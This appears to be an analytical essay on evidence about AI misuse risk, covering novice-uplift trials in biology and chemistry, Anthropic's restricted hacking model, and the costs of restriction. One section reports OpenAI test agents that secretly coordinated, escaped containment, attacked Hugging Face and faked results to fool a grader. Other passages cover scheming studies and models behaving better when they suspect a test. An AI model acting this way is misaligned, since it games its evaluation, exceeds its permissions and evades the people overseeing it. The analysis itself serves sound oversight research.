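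The risk is harder to assess when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because users can retrain the model. OpenAI tried to assess it in August 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to be as capable as possible at biology, as a malicious user might. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and rated below its high-risk category. It was perhaps slightly more capable at biology than other open models. OpenAI took these results as a reason to release gpt-oss.

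Trying to elicit a model's most dangerous capabilities before publishing it is the right approach. But OpenAI judged its own product against its own threshold, and it compared models with other models, without human participants. The standard was also generous, because the comparison was with o3, the model that had beaten 94% of the virologists.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the largest written trial of novices up to that point. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of biological experiments eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. People who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had worked on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models alone often did better than novices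 using them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

This result calls for some care because ten of the participants did all the written questions, a few found published answers to some of them online, and everybody knew whether they had a model. A ratio also looks large when the comparison group scores poorly. Even so, participants with a model were about four times as accurate as the comparison group, which is hard to explain away. This damages the critics' first objection, because the comparison group could search the same internet.

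### Novices in a real laboratory

The objection about laboratory work was harder to test because the test needed a laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, provided one in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

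The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference closest to significance was in a basic task, growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider and significant. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model devised after the fact to pool the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible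 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is the best evidence available on whether AI helps untrained people do hands-on biology, and it suggests that mid-2025 models helped modestly. Its main weakness is that so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, so both the planners and the forecasters overestimated the novices and the models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, was one of the two funders and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

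### What a null result can rule out

People often quote a null result, in which researchers find no statistically significant difference, as proof that there is none. Suppose a model doubles the success rate of novices from 5% to 10%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, about four people would succeed without the model and seven or eight with it. Luck often produces a gap of that size, so a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about one time in five and give a null result the rest of the time. Researchers would need about 435 people in each group to detect it four times out of five.

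Hong and colleagues make a similar calculation for their own trial, which used a one-sided test. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial still narrows the range of plausible effects. For the three central tasks, the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The models of mid-2025 therefore almost certainly did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed at these tasks. But the trial does not show that the models made no difference, and advocates of restriction cannot cite it as evidence of an undetected doubling of the success rate.

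Companies now base release decisions on results like these. The AI company Reflection described a test of its Beam model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices had five hours to plan a dangerous laboratory task using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model that was already available. The comparison was sensible for a company that wanted to know what its own release would add. The report describes the sample as small, mentions a significant outlier, and warns that the study is not statistically significant. It then concludes that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

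That conclusion does not follow. The trial was too small to rule out a difference between the two models. Every participant also had one model or the other, so the trial could not have shown whether both help a great deal. The mistake matters less because Reflection treated the trial as only one piece of evidence among several. A release committee that receives such a claim should ask whether the trial included a group that worked without any model.

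### Amazon's trial and the evidence on chemical weapons

The largest trial so far avoids that mistake. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 people with at most some university training in the relevant field. Each wrote a plan for an imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group used only the internet, and another had an unreleased model from the start. A third wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

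Before looking at the data, the researchers defined material uplift as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. By that definition, the model gave no material uplift for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, and biology gave the least cause for concern. The model did give material uplift for radiological attacks. Amazon added safeguards against this before wider release and reports that the model then passed a second test.

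Setting the threshold beforehand is an advance on the earlier trials, but the rule is strict, which makes a null result more likely. The model improved the practical side of chemical plans when people used it for revision, but this did not count because plans written from scratch showed no matching improvement. The groups being compared are also smaller than the total of 527 suggests, since that total covers four fields and three groups, with about 45 people in each combination. The researchers stress that nobody carried out a plan, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

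Reviewers thought the chemical attack plans written with the model had, on average, at least an 11% chance of causing mass casualties. In a database of past chemical plots, only about 3% had done so. The first figure reflects experts' guesses about written plans and the second is the record of real plots, so the gap between them doesn't show that the model nearly quadruples the danger. Only the comparison with the internet group measures the model's contribution, which fell short of the threshold.

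Apart from this trial, the public evidence on chemical weapons is thin. In 2022, drug-discovery software proposed toxic molecules, but nobody tested its predictions. The developers of the Swiss open model Apertus removed its refusals and asked it for instructions for making several kinds of weapon, including chemical ones. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), none of the instructions was enough by itself to make a weapon at home, and none went beyond what is on the web. The test had no human participants and left out biological weapons, partly because making those requires specialised equipment. Such a check may be proportionate for a medium-sized model that is well behind the best ones.

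### High scores and hands-on skill

A high score on written questions does not prove that somebody could carry out an attack. The two trials published in February 2026 both gave novices leading models from around the middle of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models made novices four times as accurate on written and computer tasks, but made no detectable difference to how many finished the central laboratory work.

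Hong and colleagues offer some explanations. Experts write the questions in most tests, using technical terms a novice may not know. A novice may also spend a week acting on a wrong answer that an expert could recognise. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than to learn by reading. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

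Specialists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The main dispute about AI and biological weapons is now how much protection it gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological disasters, that people lump together very different skills. In their view, basic techniques can be learned in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They add that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, compete in a contest to engineer living things.

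Those students have teachers, equipment and one another, whereas the novices in the Active Site trial had equipment but no teachers. Their results partly support each side. More than half of them learned to grow cells without any AI, as Jia and colleagues would predict, but only about one in twenty completed the whole central sequence. Which side is right therefore depends on whether a real attack would need the whole sequence or only the easy part. A public study cannot settle that without describing the route to an attack, so a legislator may have to rely on a confidential briefing.

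A second analysis of the trial has weakened the case for tacit knowledge as the main obstacle. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked at one task that begins with a choice people can make entirely at a computer. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested a success rate of 21% in the lab. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a choice that could have worked. If those are the right people to count, the success rate in the lab was 41%.

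The models had often given wrong advice at that step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial to find a larger effect. They acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because the others might have failed at the bench anyway. Even so, some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of bad advice, which better models can correct.

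AI's progress in biology is still uneven. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had found models better at answering biology questions but still struggling to complete a design task from start to finish.

Attackers also face barriers other than skill. The Active Site trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. In 2024, OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information a quick search could already turn up, and reasoned that since biological terrorism is rare, something other than information must be limiting it. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, or about one in 5,800, with a median death toll of zero. Almost all of that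 period came before an attacker could ask an AI for expert advice, so the record is less reassuring about the future.

### People the trials leave out

Most of these trials study novices because companies' safety policies focus on whether a model would enable an attack by somebody who could not otherwise mount one. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training, reasoning that they could already plan an attack. Novices are convenient for researchers to study, but people with some training may matter more. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In OpenAI's trial the biologists gained more than the students, though the biologists also had the version of the model that did not refuse.

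The available evidence on real use points the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on five worrying cases involving its Claude models. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists. Five cases selected by one company cannot show how common such use is, and they include no comparison with what those scientists could have done unaided. But a trial that enrols only beginners would not cover any of these cases.

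### How the two sides have responded

The critics' original objection about laboratory work has held up much better than their objection about public information. LeCun, who calls the danger overstated, could fairly cite the Active Site trial in support, at least for 2025 models. Kapoor co-wrote the 2026 report in which Bengio and colleagues state that advances in AI's scientific abilities "have heightened concerns" about biological weapons. That statement is compatible with his earlier criticism of incomplete studies.

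When the laboratory trial found no significant effect, some advocates replied that the models had been too old. That could become an excuse for dismissing every null result, since any trial that takes a year will test last year's models. Here, though, the second analysis gives the reply some support, because it identifies specific mistakes and shows that newer models avoid them.

Researchers could test the two explanations by repeating the laboratory trial with current models. If manual skill is the obstacle, about one novice in twenty should finish the central tasks again, with or without AI. If bad advice was the obstacle, noticeably more of the AI group should finish. Another trial with 153 people would probably detect only a very large improvement. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%, the organisers would need about 870 people and a lot of laboratory space.

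## Weigh the evidence on hacking and on agents that exceed their instructions

Until 2026, a critic could fairly describe AI that breaks into computers or ignores its makers' instructions as a mostly hypothetical danger. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make a model generally available because of its skill at hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) attacked another company, though nobody had told them to. People agree on most of the facts of both events but disagree sharply about what they mean.

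### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

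Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to repair their own systems, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It hoped to release models of similar ability more widely once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous output. In October 2026 it opened a scheme that security professionals can apply to join, with three levels of access.

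Anthropic also limited what it published about the flaws. It described some that the makers had already repaired. For many others it published only a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the description and anyone can check that it matches the hash. This method lets researchers delay publishing the details without losing credit for the discovery, which was the purpose of the private archives that Wasil and colleagues proposed.

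### The sceptics' case

LeCun calls the danger of AI hacking overstated but has offered no measurements. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle produced some within two days of the announcement. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them with open weights. All eight models found the flaw in the server operating system FreeBSD, although Anthropic had presented it as a major discovery. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small open model identified the whole problem, but another classified the code as sound. Several small models did better than much more expensive ones on a harmless piece of code that looks dangerous. Fort concluded that no single model is best at every security task, and that the expertise built into the system around a model matters more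 than the model.

Many sceptics relied on this test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the security expert Bruce Schneier and the writers Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who cited it. The essay objects that Fort told the models where to look and hinted at what they might find. Fort had acknowledged that this did not test a complete search. Recognising a flaw in one function does not show that a model could find that function in a program with hundreds of thousands of files.

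False alarms are another problem. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one model recognised every time that the code was now safe, and three reported a flaw every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them are flawed. A model that catches all ten but also flags half of the sound ones will produce about 5,000 reports, of which one in 500 is real. An attacker or a defender would still have to do most of the work of finding the real flaws.

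Fort replied to such criticism in the comments on another copy of the essay. He thought his critics were confusing a small experiment with Aisle's full system, which he believes matches Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws and sometimes does better. Aisle has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it has also found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. This is good evidence that AI could find serious flaws before Mythos Preview existed. Fort grants that Anthropic's model stands out at building working attacks, since none of the small models reproduced its most inventive step.

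Other sceptics complained that they could not check the claims. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not try the model and nobody had made clear what part people had played in finding the flaws. That complaint was reasonable in the first days, and withholding any model creates the same problem.

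### What outside tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did get access to Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

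In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence, treating finding security flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

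The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

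Aisle and Anthropic therefore both have a case, though for different skills. Even some people who were alarmed allowed for exaggeration. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, responded to a charge of alarmism by saying he was "50/50" on the question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model fitted the trend after accounting for its size and the time that had passed, but still found its hacking ability "quite scary".

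Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them helps a release committee identify the added risk. Criminals could already find flaws with cheaper tools, but general release would have let them exploit flaws quickly and reliably, including publicly known ones that hospitals and small firms have not repaired. Withholding the model gave defenders time to reduce that risk. The time was limited, since the best open models in October were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. With that lag, an open model as good as an ordinary closed model from April would have appeared by about November, and one as good as Mythos Preview probably somewhat later.

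### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at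 least four hours when it began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many of their ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the secret codes without solving anything. But they believed an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject codes obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face less to steal answers than to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes.

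The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* includes an excerpt in which one agent declines because it judged the attack malicious. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the records, and all the faked entries were small and obvious trials. In a shorter summary of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents wanted to fool the automated grader and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

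The figures for agents and messages are fairly solid, but the account of motives is less reliable. The investigators took no payment and had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove unpublished information from their report. The records were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several of the AI readers' errors, found that these readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and could not rule out that the readers had lied.

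### Leaky containers or a loss of control

LeCun thinks the episode shows poor engineering. He told Fortune in October that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of computer security (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

OpenAI's own account supports him on this. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) admits that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it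 was happening. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of The Batch, a newsletter that wants better engineering and no pause in AI development, relays OpenAI's statement that monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance. OpenAI had not been running these monitors on the tests.

The agents' instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, which is evidence against LeCun's other claim, that they did exactly what people had asked of them. He is right in one sense, because OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded cheating and breaking out of bounds, and that both had become more common as training went on. But this means OpenAI had trained its models to do something it did not want and had not noticed, as people who worry about losing control of AI have long predicted. The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the claim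 that people cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI system.

OpenAI is among those who take the episode as a warning, calling it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, wrote in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the danger of agents amplifying one another's misbehaviour is "no longer purely theoretical". His research suggests that group size can change how agents behave, so testing one agent at a time may miss the problem.

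The two readings explain different parts of what happened. Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. In *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026), the researcher describes a wide divide between security experts and AI safety researchers, and the argument over Hugging Face seems to come from that divide. Still, the two readings lead to different expectations about what will happen next.

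| What to watch | If weak containment is the main cause | If the models' training is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm after companies seal their tests | It nearly stops | It continues wherever agents need real access to do their work |
| Different models in equally leaky tests | They behave much alike | Some break in and others hold back |
| New models trained without rewards for cheating | They still exploit any gap they find | They try far less often, even on unfamiliar tasks |

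The evidence so far is mixed. The Batch lists incidents in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In several of them, a faulty test set-up or a weak password let the agents through, as LeCun would expect. But when Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems, they stopped each time before finishing, according to Google, while OpenAI's agents kept going for days. If that is accurate, the outcome depends on the model as well as on how securely it is contained. Some incidents had nothing to do with hacking tests. For example, a Claude model that was supposed to perform example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

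OpenAI's own comparisons are more informative. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one, so impossible tasks were evidently a large part of the cause. OpenAI also found that running a model with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce how often it compromised its surroundings by more than a hundredfold.

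That is a large improvement, but whether it is enough depends on the starting failure rate and the number of runs. If, hypothetically, the rate fell from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a million runs would still produce a thousand failures. The model itself has not changed, so the protection works only while the surrounding software is in place.

A better test would count failed escape attempts as well as successful ones. Researchers could give the same agents solvable and impossible tasks in a well-sealed environment, with and without the chance to communicate, and record how often they try to leave. They could then repeat this with a model whose training had not rewarded cheating. METR's investigators could not do any of this because their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*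 reports that, shortly before the investigation began, METR had asked companies to allow inquiries into the agents' motives, and the origins of those motives, in the most serious incidents. Anyone who wants to know whether LeCun is right should support such inquiries.

Neither reading makes the episode strong evidence for the extinction forecasts. The agents did gather access and passwords, as the standard argument predicts any system with a goal will. But that argument also predicts that a system will try to keep itself running, and many of these agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. Their aim was also narrow, since they were only trying to get a good score.

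### Laboratory evidence for scheming

Before 2026, most evidence that AI might work against its makers came from experiments on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues an aim its developers do not share. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who seemed to form sentences in sign language. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

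In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on scheming had similar faults. They said it relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper control conditions, had no clear theory of what scheming is, and described models in words such as "wants" and "pretends" that assume what the experiment should prove. Without ruling out scheming, they wanted researchers to state a hypothesis beforehand and show that the behaviour disappears when its supposed cause is absent.

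Some later work meets that standard better. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. They measured how often models took such actions across many different situations, before and after training designed to prevent them. The rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The study compares frequencies rather than reporting anecdotes, though the researchers designed the situations to tempt the model.

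The complaint about contrived situations does not apply to the Hugging Face episode, since nobody designed it to produce misbehaviour. The other complaints still apply, because Wijk and colleagues counted what agents did but had no control group, and much of their account interprets what agents wrote. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the agents "built an organization" with a "boss" and "sacrificed their own", the kind of language Summerfield and colleagues warned about. OpenAI's comparison of solved and unsolved tasks is closer to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. It suggests that the agents were cheating under pressure, and there is much less sign of a hidden long-term plan.

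### When a model suspects a test

Models' reasoning now often mentions that they may be in a test, which makes all such experiments harder to interpret. In the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the training that reduced covert actions also made the models more likely to recognize that they were being evaluated, and this recognition made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

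Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that safe models pass a test 99% of the time while dangerous ones pass 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%, so the committee learns almost nothing from it.

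Alarming results are also weaker evidence when a model takes the scenario for fiction, because it may play the villain if the story seems to call for one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and dangerous models fail the test 80% of the time. If safe models fail 1% of the time, a failure raises the probability of danger to about 90%. If safe models play along and fail 30% of the time, the same failure raises it only to about 23%. A committee should therefore ask for evidence of how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

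The agents that attacked Hugging Face certainly knew they were in a test, because their instructions described one. But they also recognised that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. A model may therefore do harm even when it believes it is in a test.

### What bears on publishing research

Most of these facts concern who may use a model and how securely its makers run it. Mythos Preview was dangerous because of what it could do for a user, so Anthropic limited who could use it. OpenAI needed better isolation, monitoring and training. Baronchelli also focused on deployment, which he recommended slowing "while continuing the research needed to understand" the risks.

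The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured came from instructions and software it controls, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out. OpenAI also expects attackers to organise groups of agents deliberately. A committee considering an open release should therefore test the model without its protections and in groups of agents.

The case for restricting papers is much narrower. Anthropic attributes its model's hacking skill to general ability at coding and reasoning, so suppressing papers on AI hacking would not have prevented it. A government that wanted to prevent it by restricting publication would have to restrict research on making AI better at programming, which would be close to the ban in the draft treaty. If, as Fort argues, the system around a model matters more than the model, withholding models achieves less, but a paper explaining how to build such a system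 adds more risk than sceptics usually assume.

Publication did contribute slightly to the July incident. The agents used the published ExploitGym paper to work out the secret codes and to guess, wrongly, how OpenAI graded the test. Test designers have a reason to keep some grading details private, which would hardly hinder other scientists.

Publication also helped the companies trace the attack to its source. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, and when its own alerts went off on 19 July, the two companies could compare their findings and recognise that they came from the same incident. A rule that discouraged companies from publishing accounts of attacks would have made that harder.

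The strongest reason to hold back a paper is that it describes a weakness nobody has fixed. The weakness may be in one program or in methods that many programs share, as with some of the AI discoveries in cryptography in late 2026. An editor needs to know who can fix the weakness and how long they need.

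## Count what a restriction costs

Critics overstate the contrast between the harms of restriction, which they call certain, and a catastrophe that may never come. They say restrictions stop scientists from checking one another's results, take models away from safety researchers, slow down defenders, shut out universities and poorer countries, and concentrate power in a few firms and states. Scientists and defenders have certainly lost access to things they needed, but hardly anybody has measured how much harm this did. The claim that restrictions would damage democracy is also mostly a forecast, so critics who reject speculation should be just as suspicious of it.

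### Checking results

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks openness made machine learning advance. Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, calls this openness "frictionless reproducibility", a term from the statistician David Donoho. Researchers shared data, code and standard tests, competed on the same tasks, and could immediately rerun a rival's work. Recht credits this practice with progress in classifying images and predicting the structure of proteins. He complains that companies have since closed off their research, partly with "fantastical stories about sci-fi safety".

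The history is plausible, but it can't show how much of the progress came from openness, because computers also became much faster in those decades. Nobody seems to have counted the errors that go uncorrected when a company keeps a method to itself.

Individual cases show how outsiders correct errors. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND could correct a count in the Active Site trial only because they had the participants' notebooks. So when an editor lets authors withhold data, outsiders lose more of their ability to correct errors than the length of the missing material suggests.

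Another problem with closed models, Kapoor and colleagues point out, is that companies regularly retire them, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. A downloaded model stays available, so open weights help replication, but they allow only part of it. A model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and outsiders cannot check this without the data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires. Recht compares such a release to a program without its source code.

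### Safety research

Researchers in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, need the weights because outsiders can see only a closed model's answers. Safety filters can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a team that needed a model without filters because it was simulating how people behave online, including abuse.

Academics value open models. Yoav Artzi, a professor at Cornell, calls them a "lifeline" for academic research, including his own, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both know the research, but neither estimates how many studies would stop if researchers lost access.

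The loss also depends on what the rule restricts. If it limited only new releases, researchers would still have every model already published, and they could use those to study many questions about how language models work. The limit would do more harm to research on the newest abilities. Researchers are unlikely to learn from a small 2024 model why hundreds of agents joined an attack in July 2026. Companies could give vetted researchers access to newer models, but those researchers would then need permission from the companies they were examining.

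### Defence against attacks

The best-documented case of a restriction slowing defenders came after the July attack on Hugging Face, when closed models refused to help the company. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company instead used an open model, GLM-5.2, which analysed the attacker's actions in hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, no stolen passwords left the company.

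Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready, but said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A scheme that gave verified defenders unfiltered access to closed models would have prevented the refusals, but the company would still have had to send its passwords to somebody else. A rule that withheld only models more capable than GLM-5.2 would not have affected the work.

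Restrictions on closed models can hurt defenders too. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that within three days about 100 security specialists, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, protested that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". They were well placed to judge, but nobody seems to have measured how many repairs the order delayed or how many attacks succeeded as a result.

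Some advocates of openness go further and claim that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei, in his July statement for Anthropic, thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years to organise. He reasonably treats this as an empirical question. Until somebody tests it, a committee can count faster defence as a benefit of openness in cybersecurity, where a software update can fix a flaw in days, but should not assume the same benefit in biology.

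### Money, universities and poorer countries

The most widely quoted figure for the value of open models is $25 billion a year. According to MIT Sloan, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models. Closed models handled about 80% of the text. Open models performed about 90% as well and cost 87% less to run. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide would save the $25 billion if they moved to open models wherever those were the better choice.

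This is what customers could save by changing their behaviour, not the cost of restricting open models. A ban would remove that opportunity along with whatever they already save. Part of the saving would also be lost revenue for closed developers, so the world as a whole would gain less than customers saved. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) suggests that customers had not switched because they were paying for reliability, for a product that fits their other systems, and to avoid the trouble of moving.

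The figure is also out of date, since it uses traffic from May to September 2025. Mozilla found that by August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open, so users there may already be getting much of the saving. Price gaps remain large. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports that in Hugging Face's autumn survey, the open model GLM-5.2 did better than Claude Fable 5 at designing web pages. GLM-5.2's list price is $4.40 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

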